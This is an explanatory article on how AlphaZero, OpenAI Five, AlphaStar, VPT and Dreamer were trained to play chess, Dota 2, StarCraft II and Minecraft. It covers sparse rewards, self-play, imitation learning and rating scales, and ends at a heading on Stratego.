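# How self-play, reward shaping and human imitation trained game agents to win

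## The four games and how their agents were trained

A game-playing agent is a computer program that observes a game and picks its moves. For decades programmers wrote most of an agent's knowledge by hand. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the classic design as a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scores each position. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way.

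Between 2017 and 2025, researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and OpenAI built agents that learned most of this knowledge instead. AlphaZero learned chess, OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, and VPT and two versions of Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. In all four games, an agent either succeeds only at the end of a long contest or almost never succeeds as a beginner, and the researchers got around this difficulty in different ways.

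### The games

In chess, two players take turns on a board that both can see in full. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot stop, and many games between strong players end in a draw. A game usually lasts about 80 moves, with around 35 legal choices each time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm.

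Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, gathers gold and experience to make that hero stronger, and fights alongside a stream of weaker units that no player controls. A match lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. The game runs at 30 frames per second, and the agent, OpenAI Five, acted on every fourth frame. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) therefore puts a match at roughly 20,000 steps. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. On an average step, the agent had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero. OpenAI simplified the game somewhat by having its agent play only 17 of the 117 heroes and by removing the items that let one player control several units at once.

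StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players, who act at the same time. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and loses when all their buildings are gone. A match lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Players see enemy units only where friendly units can see them, and must move a camera around the map to see the full detail.

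Minecraft has no opponent to beat, so researchers had to choose a goal for their agents. The player explores a randomly generated world of blocks in first person, gathers materials and turns them into tools. Researchers settled on the diamond, a rare item found deep underground. Mining one requires an iron pickaxe, which in turn requires smelted iron, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and other items, starting with a log of wood. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) count 12 items on this path, including the diamond, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) set their agent a goal one step further on, a diamond pickaxe, which more often than not takes a proficient human over 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

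### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. In a toy example, a corridor has four squares, numbered 0 to 3, with a diamond on square 3. The agent starts on square 0 and moves left or right at each step, though moving left from square 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching the diamond earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns 0.

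The agent's *policy* is the function that turns what it observes into a probability for each action. Before training, the policy in the corridor might give left and right a probability of one half each on every square. In the systems for the four games, the policy is a neural network. OpenAI Five's network has about 159 million adjustable numbers, called parameters.

The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

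R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the diamond collects a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, while one that wastes two steps on the way gets 0.66. Discounting therefore favours speed, but it also reduces the weight of distant rewards. DreamerV3, the 2023 version of Dreamer, has a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away (about 17 seconds of Minecraft) keeps a little over a third of its weight. OpenAI's team expressed the same choice as a horizon, the game time per step divided by 1 − γ, and lengthened it from 60 to 840 seconds during training. AlphaStar's builders applied no discount to the result of the match because they wanted the reward to reflect only winning.

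A *value function* estimates the return expected from a situation under the current policy. For the policy that moves at random, the values of squares 0, 1 and 2 are about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74. For a policy that always goes right, they are 0.81, 0.90 and 1. The learning algorithm can use this estimate to evaluate a move before the episode ends, which matters a lot when an episode lasts 20,000 steps.

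A *policy gradient* method uses that judgement to adjust the policy. After each action it computes the *advantage*, the return minus the value of the square where the agent stood, and changes the parameters θ in proportion to

(R − V(s)) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a the action, π(a | s) the probability that the policy gave to that action, V the value function, and ∇ log π(a | s) the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. Suppose the untrained agent stands on square 2. If it steps right, the return is 1 and the advantage is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, so the update makes that step more likely next time. If it steps left, it can expect 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.47, an advantage of about −0.26, and the update makes the step less likely. Repeated over many episodes, this pushes the probability of going right towards 1 on every square. None of it can start, however, until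 some episode has reached the diamond by luck.

OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and VPT use more elaborate versions of this rule, and DreamerV3 uses something close to the plain version. Its successor, Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), uses the sign of the advantage but ignores its size. AlphaZero instead trains its policy to match the move probabilities that a search produces.

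This kind of search requires an exact simulator, which the rules of chess provide. The Dreamer agents instead learn a *world model*, a network that predicts how the game will respond to actions, and practise inside its predictions. When DreamerV3 plays, it samples actions from its trained policy without looking ahead. The three agents for competitive games also need opponents, so they trained mostly against current or earlier copies of themselves, which is called *self-play*.

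### Learning from people

An agent can also learn from recordings of human play. The simplest method is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the action that a person took, given everything the person had seen so far. The algorithm minimises

−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the human action at step t and o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to that point. In the corridor, suppose that a recorded player steps right from square 2. A policy that gave this step a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11. No reward enters the calculation. The method therefore works even where a beginner would never stumble on success, but it reproduces the habits of whoever made the recordings, mistakes included.

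Imitation also requires a record of the players' actions, which StarCraft replays contain. Online videos of Minecraft lack this record, so VPT first trained a separate network to infer the key presses and mouse movements from the footage.

Designers often start with cloning and follow it with reinforcement learning. To stop the second stage from erasing what the agent learned in the first, they can add a *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, here the cloned one. In one common form, the divergence is the sum over actions of π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). If the reference gives left and right one half each and the agent goes right with probability 0.9, the penalty on that square is 0.37 times the weight the designers chose. AlphaStar, VPT and Dreamer 4 all used a penalty of this type in training.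 A *prior* is information about good play that an agent has before its own trial and error, whether from recordings, hand-written rules or earlier training.

### Measuring strength

Reward is a poor measure of skill in self-play, because an agent playing its own copy wins about half the time however good it gets. Researchers use rating scales instead. The *Elo* scale, which comes from chess, converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. A player 200 points ahead should score about 76%, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's training in Elo points, but cautioned that frequent draws compress the scale in chess compared with shogi or Go.

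StarCraft II has its own match-making rating (MMR), which resembles Elo but uses a different scale. Vinyals and colleagues give a player's chance of winning as approximately Φ(gap/568), where gap is the player's MMR lead and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A 400-point lead gives about a 76% chance of winning, much less than the same lead gives in Elo.

*TrueSkill*, a related system from Microsoft, estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. Berner and colleagues set the zero of their scale at an agent that plays at random, and a gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. A scripted bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254. That version is about thirty steps above random play, where each step is a player that would beat the previous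 one 80% of the time.

### The recipes side by side

The six systems had similar objectives, but their builders rewarded them for different things and gave them very different amounts of human data.

| Agent | Designers' objective | Training reward | Human data | Search or learned model | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, by Silver and colleagues | Win at chess, shogi and Go | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | None | Tree search using the exact rules | 2017: 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against the chess program Stockfish |
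| OpenAI Five, by Berner and colleagues | Beat professionals at Dota 2 | Winning, plus gold, experience, health, enemy buildings and other gains, less the opponents' average | Item-purchase statistics, only to vary the training games | Neither | 2019: 2–0 against the world champions, OG; 99.4% of 7,257 public games |
| AlphaStar, by Vinyals and colleagues | Win at StarCraft II | +1, 0 or −1 for the result, plus occasional rewards for following a human strategy | 971,000 replays | Neither | 2019: Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players |
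| VPT, by Baker and colleagues | Make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes | A reward for each item on the way, larger for later items | About 70,000 hours of online video, plus 1,962 hours of recorded play to label it | A learned model that labels the videos; none in play | 2022: diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues | Find a diamond | +1 for each of 12 items, and 0.01 per heart of health gained or lost | None | Learned world model | 2023: every trained agent found diamonds, though in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training |
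| Dreamer 4, by Hafner and colleagues | Find a diamond after training on recordings alone | Predicted success at 20 tasks | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Learned world model | 2025: diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) published the DreamerV3 result in a journal two years after the preprint, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. To their knowledge, DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a hand-made sequence of lessons.

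The three Minecraft percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the agents played and trained under different conditions. VPT and Dreamer 4 worked the game's menus with a mouse and keyboard, as people do, while DreamerV3 had ready-made crafting commands and an easier way of breaking blocks. Episodes lasted 10 minutes for VPT, 30 for DreamerV3 and 60 for Dreamer 4. VPT's reinforcement learning took about 1.3 million episodes in the real game, whereas Dreamer 4 did not interact with the game during training. VPT's main cloning run used 720 graphics processors for nine days, while DreamerV3 trained on one for about the same time. OpenAI Five's public record is also hard to interpret, because its builders counted 3,140 games that the human side abandoned among the 7,215 wins. They note that people often quit when they were losing, and sometimes before the match had properly begun.

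In everyday talk, an agent's "goal" can mean three different things. The *designers' objective* is what the builders wanted, such as winning the match. The *training reward* is the number that the learning algorithm increases, and it may differ from the objective. For example, OpenAI's team wanted victories over professionals but also rewarded its agent for gaining gold. The *pursued goal* is the outcome that best explains and predicts the trained agent's choices, including in situations unlike its training. In the corridor, the diamond is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that seeks diamonds and one that just goes right would both have perfect training records. Their behavior would differ only if the diamond were somewhere else.

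We can ask two questions about the four games. Which objectives with rare or late rewards can an agent reach by its own trial and error, and which need a prior? And what did the agents actually pursue once they were trained?

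## What makes an objective sparse

An objective is sparse when its reward is zero almost everywhere, because success is rare, comes only at the end of a long episode, or both. Rare success makes it hard for the agent to reach any reward at all, which is the problem of *exploration*. When success comes late, the agent may collect plenty of rewards but must work out which of its thousands of earlier actions led to them, which is the problem of *credit assignment*.

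### Reaching a first success

If a beginner succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. In the four-square corridor, if an episode lasts only three steps, an agent that moves at random must go right three times in a row to reach the diamond. The chance of this is 1/8, so it needs eight episodes on average. If the diamond were 20 steps away and the episode lasted 20 steps, it would need about a million episodes.

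Baker and colleagues give a similar calculation for Minecraft. Collecting one log takes three seconds of hitting a tree, or 60 consecutive attack actions in VPT's interface. Even if it already faces the tree, a policy that attacks with probability one half at each step has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about 9 in 10¹⁹. VPT's entire reinforcement learning stage lasted about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ frames. If a new attempt could start on every frame, the chance of collecting a single log would be about 1 in 80 million.

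The team also trained a randomly initialised network with the same reward for each item on the way to the diamond pickaxe. It received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, though it occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves. The reward was extremely sparse for a beginner, even though it is fairly dense for a competent player.

The odds of getting a log depend on the policy as much as on the game. An agent that attacks with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 would get one about once in 560 attempts. The odds also depend on the interface. If a single command meant "hit the tree until the log comes loose", the agent that attacks with probability 0.5 would succeed half the time.

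Random play does much better in chess. In *Statistics on random chess games*, Labelle (2016) simulated 29.28 billion games between players who picked every legal move with equal probability. Checkmate ended 15.46% of them, split almost evenly between White and Black. The rest were draws, mostly because neither side had enough pieces left to give checkmate. In *One billion random games*, forum user sje found 15.3% under slightly different rules for draws. Those games lasted 334 turns on average, about four times as long as an ordinary game. Go is easier still because its scoring normally rules out draws, so even random players produce a winner if they finish the game.

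The reward in chess comes only at the end of the game, but a beginner easily finds it when the opponent is also a beginner. A player who moves at random wins about one game in 13 against another random player. Diamonds in Minecraft also come late, but they are rarely found.

### The information in a win or a loss

Once an agent succeeds occasionally, the odds determine how much it can learn from each attempt. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the value function correctly predicts a return of p. A success then has an advantage of 1 − p and a failure has an advantage of −p. The average squared advantage is

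p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is also the variance of the result. It equals 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. A rare success still produces a large update when it happens. The trouble is that the agent gets about 99 failures for each success, and each of these has an advantage of just −0.01.

Researchers who train language models on pass-or-fail tasks have studied this effect. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) proves that p(1 − p) limits the average squared size of a policy gradient update, so updates must be small when the odds are lopsided but aren't necessarily large when the odds are even. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) compares several measures of the learning signal and shows that all of them peak at even odds. One is entropy, the average information in a result, measured in bits. Another is the chance that a group of N attempts includes at least one success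 and one failure, which is 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. If all the attempts end the same way, comparing them gives the algorithm no basis for preferring one action over another.

| Chance of success | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Chance that eight attempts include both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.8% |

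An agent that wins 99% of its games learns as little from each one as an agent that loses 99%. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses the winning case, where a model solves a task on every attempt, so all the advantages are zero and training on that task stalls. A useful opponent is therefore about as strong as the agent, and self-play provides one.

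Equal strength does not help much, however, if most games are drawn. If a draw counts as half a win, the result of a chess game played with random moves has a variance of about 0.04, less than a sixth of the variance of an even contest without draws. Better play can make draws more common. In the same forum thread, the programmer H. G. Muller describes making a random player much stronger by having it favour captures, which reduced the share of games ending in checkmate to about 5%.

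### Tracing a result to its causes

Even a perfectly balanced contest yields only one result per game. OpenAI Five takes about 20,000 actions in a match. If winning were the only reward, the simplest policy gradient method, with no discount, would credit every action in a victory with the same return, including the mistakes. Good actions would stand out only because they occur more often in games the agent wins, and that difference can take many games to show.

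For example, suppose one decision raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. A single game's result has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If we compare n games with the decision and n games without it, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n). For the one-point gap to be twice this error, n must be 20,000, so judging one decision takes 40,000 games. A value function can shorten the process, but it also has to learn from game results.

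The discount factor γ also reduces the credit that early actions get for a late reward. Berner and colleagues calculate the horizon as H = T / (1 − γ), where T, the time per step, is 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes, and a γ of 0.99996 gives about an hour. In a match of 20,000 steps, the final result keeps less than a millionth of its weight at the first action under the three-minute horizon and about 45% under the one-hour horizon. The team used the three-minute horizon in its baseline experiments, which included rewards for intermediate gains, and the one-hour horizon in a test that rewarded only the result.

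A long horizon also makes it harder to tell which actions led to a reward, because the return for each action includes everything that happens in the next hour, most of it unrelated to that action. To test whether OpenAI Five could still learn under these conditions, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several longer ones. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the original agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes). They conclude that the algorithm could credit actions for rewards that far in the future. This is good evidence for an agent that already plays well, but not for agents early in training, which the team did not expect to plan so far ahead.

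### StarCraft II in 2017

DeepMind's first reinforcement learning agents for StarCraft II ran into both problems. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released a research version of the game and tested standard methods on it, two years before AlphaStar. Their agents played against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents, which follows hand-written rules. Both sides played Terran, one of the game's three races. A game with no winner after 30 minutes counted as a tie.

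The researchers tried three network designs. One came from earlier work on Atari video games, one preserved the spatial layout of the map from layer to layer, and one combined that layout with a memory. For each design they ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. Every run lasted 600 million steps, and the agent acted once every eight frames.

They also compared two training rewards. The first, given only at the end of the game, was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second was the change in the "Blizzard score", which the game's publisher normally shows to players at the end. This score adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. It rises when workers mine and falls when the player loses units or buildings. Spending resources on a new unit doesn't change it, and neither does destroying enemy units or buildings.

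No agent learned to win even one game with either reward. The best agent trained on the game's result used the layout-preserving network without memory. It learned to avoid constant defeats by using the Terrans' ability to lift some of their buildings into the air and moving them out of the enemy's reach. A player loses only when all of their buildings are gone, and the weak opponent often failed to destroy them all within 30 minutes.

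Going from a loss to a tie raised the training reward from −1 to 0. An agent could tie by chance if it lifted its buildings at the right time. To win, it would have had to gather resources, put up the right buildings in the right order, train an army, and find and destroy everything the enemy owned. Ties could also stall learning. If an agent tied every game, its return would always be 0 and every action would have an advantage of 0, so the reward would no longer change its behavior.

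The agents trained on the Blizzard score received rewards throughout the game, but most of them just kept their initial workers mining and built nothing. The researchers had offered this reward because it is much less sparse than the game's result and correlates to some extent with winning, but the correlation was too weak for these agents to learn to build an army.

We can tell a sparse reward from a misdirected one by imagining an agent that maximises it perfectly. With the win, tie or loss reward, this agent would win whenever it could, so the reward matches the designers' objective and is just hard to learn from. With the Blizzard score, the agent earns nothing directly for attacking the enemy, and it stops earning points once it wins, so it might put off victory for as long as possible. Better exploration could solve the problem of sparse rewards, but it might make the problem of misdirected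 rewards worse.

Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, trained an agent on the Blizzard score against the second-easiest opponent and found that its score and win rate did not always rise together. While trying to improve its score, the agent could pass up a chance to attack the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win.

Besides being misdirected by the score, the agents in DeepMind's experiment did not maximise it very well. In a small practice game that DeepMind had built to reward only resource collection, the best agent averaged 3,978 points and a Grandmaster averaged 7,566. A player who trains more workers mines more in the long run, but only the best agent with the layout-preserving network learned to add them. Even with a dense reward, an agent can have exploration and credit assignment problems if the best actions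 take a while to increase the reward.

### Easier actions and easier opponents

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues concluded that the full game was a hard problem, especially without other information such as human replays, and AlphaStar's builders later tested their own agent without replays. But in 2018 a team led by the Chinese company Tencent succeeded on the same map with the same reward, the result of the match, so the 2017 results do not prove that this reward is too sparse for StarCraft II.

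*TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) changed the actions instead. Its agent played Zerg, another of the three races, and chose from a list of 165 hand-written commands. A single command could select a worker, find a valid place for a building and build it there. The list also left out any command whose requirements the player had not yet met, so the agent never had to discover those rules by trial and error. For training, the team cut the 100 attack commands to three. The agent issued one command about every two seconds, which shortened a game to between 300 and 1,200 steps and made credit assignment easier.

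With these commands, a policy that picked at random scored 13.3% against the easiest of ten opponents, counting ties as half a win, and 0% against the other nine. Some of that 13.3% may have come from ties, but the results varied, so the learning algorithm had differences to learn from. After one to two days of training against a mixture of opponents, the better of two agents scored at least 90% against each of the first nine levels and 81% against the tenth, which cheats by collecting extra resources.

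Sun and colleagues' agent needed about 60,000 games to reach a 75% win rate against the second-easiest opponent, while each of DeepMind's runs covered more than 100,000 games without a win, so the amount of practice doesn't explain the difference. The main reason is probably the hand-written commands, though the experiments also differed in other ways, including the choice of race and opponents. The commands acted as a prior because they contained a lot of human knowledge about how to play, but they didn't remove the exploration problem entirely. The agent relied on early attacks with cheap units, and human players beat it consistently once they noticed. The team partly blames the long sequence of steps needed to produce advanced units, which simple exploration rarely completes.

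How sparse an objective is depends on the strength of the opponent too. Pang and colleagues also gave their agent sequences of actions extracted from expert replays. Against easy opponents, rewarding only the result worked about as well as a hand-designed reward. Against level 7, the strongest opponent that does not cheat, it did relatively poorly. The reward was the same in both cases, but a beginner who almost never beats level 7 gets almost no information from playing it. The agent did better when it trained on levels 2 and 5 before moving up to level 7. This approach requires someone to write a series of increasingly strong opponents, whereas in self-play the opponent improves along with the agent.

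## Self-play: how AlphaZero learned from wins and losses alone

AlphaZero played every training game against itself, so it needed no scripted opponents. Its only reward was the result of each game, which is weak evidence about any single move. AlphaZero therefore searched ahead before each move, and training taught its network to predict what the search would choose. This gave the network a training signal at every move, even though the reward came only at the end of each game.

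### The network and the search

The network takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the average result for the player whose turn it is. A v of 0.2 corresponds to an expected score of 60%. The network takes the last eight positions as a stack of 8×8 grids, one of which might mark the player's own pawns. It outputs probabilities for 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets those of illegal moves to zero.

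AlphaZero then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe this search in detail for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. For each move a from each position s in the tree, the search stores a prior probability P, which comes from p, a visit count N, and the average Q of the evaluations found beyond that move. Each search in training consists of 800 simulations in chess. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

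U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

and c is a constant. U is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the visits to a move add up, so in the end Q matters most.

When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. If the game has ended at that position, the search instead uses the exact result given by the rules. The search then updates Q and N for every move along the path, reversing the sign of the evaluation for the opponent's moves.

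### One position, start to finish

Suppose a player has two legal moves. Move A wins a pawn but exposes the king, and move B is a quiet defensive move. The network outputs p = (0.8, 0.2), which strongly favors A, and v = 0.2. It evaluates the position right after A at 0.2 for our player, but once the opponent has replied, the danger to the king is plain and the evaluation falls to −0.4. Every simulation through B returns 0.1. With c = 1, the first five simulations go as follows.

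| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move tried | Evaluation returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A, which has the higher prior | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.200 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.283 | B | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.362 | 0.273 | A | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.300 | B | 0.1 |

If the evaluations stay the same, the search will have tried A 45 times and B 755 times after 800 simulations. Dividing these counts by 800 gives new move probabilities, π = (0.06, 0.94). The network's original move probabilities did not reflect the problem with A, but its evaluations one move further ahead did. The search used those evaluations to produce a much better policy.

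In training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, so here it plays B 94% of the time. The other side then runs its own search with the same network, and the game goes on until it ends. The program stores each position together with its π and the final result z, which is 1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

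(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when p equals π. The third discourages very large parameters, and its c is a separate, small constant.

Suppose our player loses, so z = −1. The first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and the update lowers v. The second term is 1.53, and it would fall to 0.22 if the network matched π exactly. The update therefore moves probability from A to B, even though the player chose B and lost. A plain policy gradient would have made B less likely, because it adjusts the probability of each move based on the result that followed.

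In AlphaZero, the result of a game affects the policy p only through the value estimate v. If similar positions lead to 50 wins, 30 draws and 20 losses, the squared error is lowest at v = 0.3, so the luck of individual games averages out. The search then uses v to compare moves, and p learns from the search. An 80-move game supplies 80 separate targets for the policy, even if it ends in a draw.

At the start of training, the network's parameters are random, so its value estimate v is noise and the search is little better than guessing. The search is more reliable near the end of a game, where some simulations reach checkmate and get an exact score. Even random games sometimes end in checkmate, so the first batches of self-play contain some wins and losses. The network can learn from these to recognise positions just before checkmate. The search can then find moves that lead to those positions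 from a few moves earlier, and further training extends this process back towards the opening.

AlphaZero also needs a way to find good moves to which its network assigns a low probability. At the start of each search, the program mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, called priors, with a weight of 25% in AlphaGo Zero. If the network gives a strong move a probability of 1% and the noise happens to give it 40%, its prior rises to about 11%. The search then tries the move often enough to test it, and can still reject it.

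### An opponent of equal strength

Self-play keeps the odds close to even as the agent improves. Once the agent stops giving away pieces, for example, so does its opponent, and the agent has to find a subtler way to win.

Silver and colleagues illustrate this progression with games from AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run. After three hours it played like a human beginner, concentrating on capturing stones. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of influence and territory, and by 70 hours they involved several battles at once. Unlike human beginners, who learn the capturing sequence called a ladder early, AlphaGo Zero learned it much later in training.

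AlphaGo Zero guarded against getting worse by testing each new version in 400 games against the best version so far. The new version replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always trained against its latest parameters.

But playing an equally strong opponent does not guarantee progress. Suppose an agent plays rock, paper, scissors against its own copy and chooses rock 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. Against this opponent, paper earns 0.4 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.4, so training shifts the agent towards paper. Once both copies mostly play paper, scissors does best, and after that rock does best again. Each new version beats the one before it, but the agent keeps cycling through the same three strategies.

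A related problem is forgetting. If no opponent plays rock for a while, training stops reinforcing the agent's answer to rock, and updates for other situations can erase it. Keeping old versions of the agent as opponents helps with both problems, and AlphaStar later used a league of them.

AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had led its builders to expect. One reason is probably that both players in Go and chess see the whole board. Such games have a best move in every position, and a player who always finds it doesn't need to guess what the opponent is planning. In rock, paper, scissors, by contrast, any predictable choice loses to someone who expects it.

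Even in chess, where both players see the whole board, one imperfect program can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Ratings based only on self-play can also mislead. AlphaGo's were unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included the results of its matches against human professionals in the calculation. Games against outside opponents are therefore much better evidence of progress.

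### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero's main outside opponent in chess was Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish used human-designed features to evaluate positions, an opening library, and precomputed endgames.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, each on 4,096 positions, starting from random parameters. It played 44 million games in nine hours. In test games at one second per move, it overtook Stockfish after about four hours, or 300,000 steps. Training was this fast in large part because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, generated the games. One chip would have needed more than two years to do what they did in the first four hours.

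Silver and colleagues then played 100 games between the finished AlphaZero and Stockfish, at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 25 games as White and 3 as Black, and drew the other 72. Critics objected to the conditions. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, and the fixed minute kept it from saving time on easy moves to use on hard ones. The Chessprogramming wiki also notes that AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage.

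The team reran the match on a larger scale for the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* in 2018. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the same number as in the 2016 championship. According to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last*, Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes of memory and access to endgame tables. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

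AlphaZero's lead appears to have shrunk in the second match. It scored 64% in the first, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57.5% in the second, which corresponds to about 52. ChessBase, however, describes the second result as roughly the same as the first and puts the lead at 104 points. The better conditions may have helped Stockfish, though longer thinking time could also have produced more draws. AlphaZero was still clearly stronger, with about 26 wins for every loss.

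To test objections to the result, Silver and colleagues also played AlphaZero against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero beat both by a large margin. It also won matches that began from each of 12 common human openings, so its success did not depend on steering games into unfamiliar positions.

The hardware question is harder to settle because the two programs ran on different kinds of chip. AlphaZero had four TPUs as well as 44 processor cores, and Stockfish could not have used TPUs. But AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Even a fairly large hardware advantage would not easily explain this result.

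Independent training runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength. The same algorithm won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo, a champion program, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero.

### The same network trained on human games

These matches show that AlphaZero did not need human games, but not whether such games would have helped. The AlphaGo Zero team ran a more direct comparison. They trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. They then gave this network the same kind of search and compared it with the network that learned by self-play.

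The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play one beat it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. It matched 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. The self-play network had evidently learned a less human but more effective style.

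It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of those professional games. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network did, but the results table shows a lower error for the self-play network, 0.177 against 0.207.

The two networks had the same design but were trained differently. The self-play network learned from 4.9 million games produced by its own search, and its policy targets were the search's full probabilities. The human-trained network learned only which move a person had chosen and, most importantly, never practised against itself. The experiment shows that self-play beats imitation alone, but it did not test whether an agent should begin with imitation.

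AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. The human head start was clearly unnecessary in Go, but we can't conclude that it was harmful, because the hand-designed features or a difference in training could also explain the gap.

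### What AlphaZero was given

Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero had no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. They list everything it used: the rules, the grid layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of noise, and a maximum game length. None of this indicates which legal move is better, so AlphaZero had almost no prior. But it relied heavily on the rules to exclude illegal moves, determine exactly which position would follow each move, and give an exact score whenever a simulation finished the game.

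AlphaZero had four advantages besides its learning algorithm. It had exact rules for practice games and a perfect simulator for search. Both players could also see everything in the game, and one side's gain was always the other's loss.

AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than without it. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the complete program was rated 5,185. A version that chose the network's most probable move was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. But this network had learned from searches throughout training, so the test doesn't measure how well self-play would work without any search. To judge that, we can look at a game in which this kind of search is not available.

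### Stratego and hidden information

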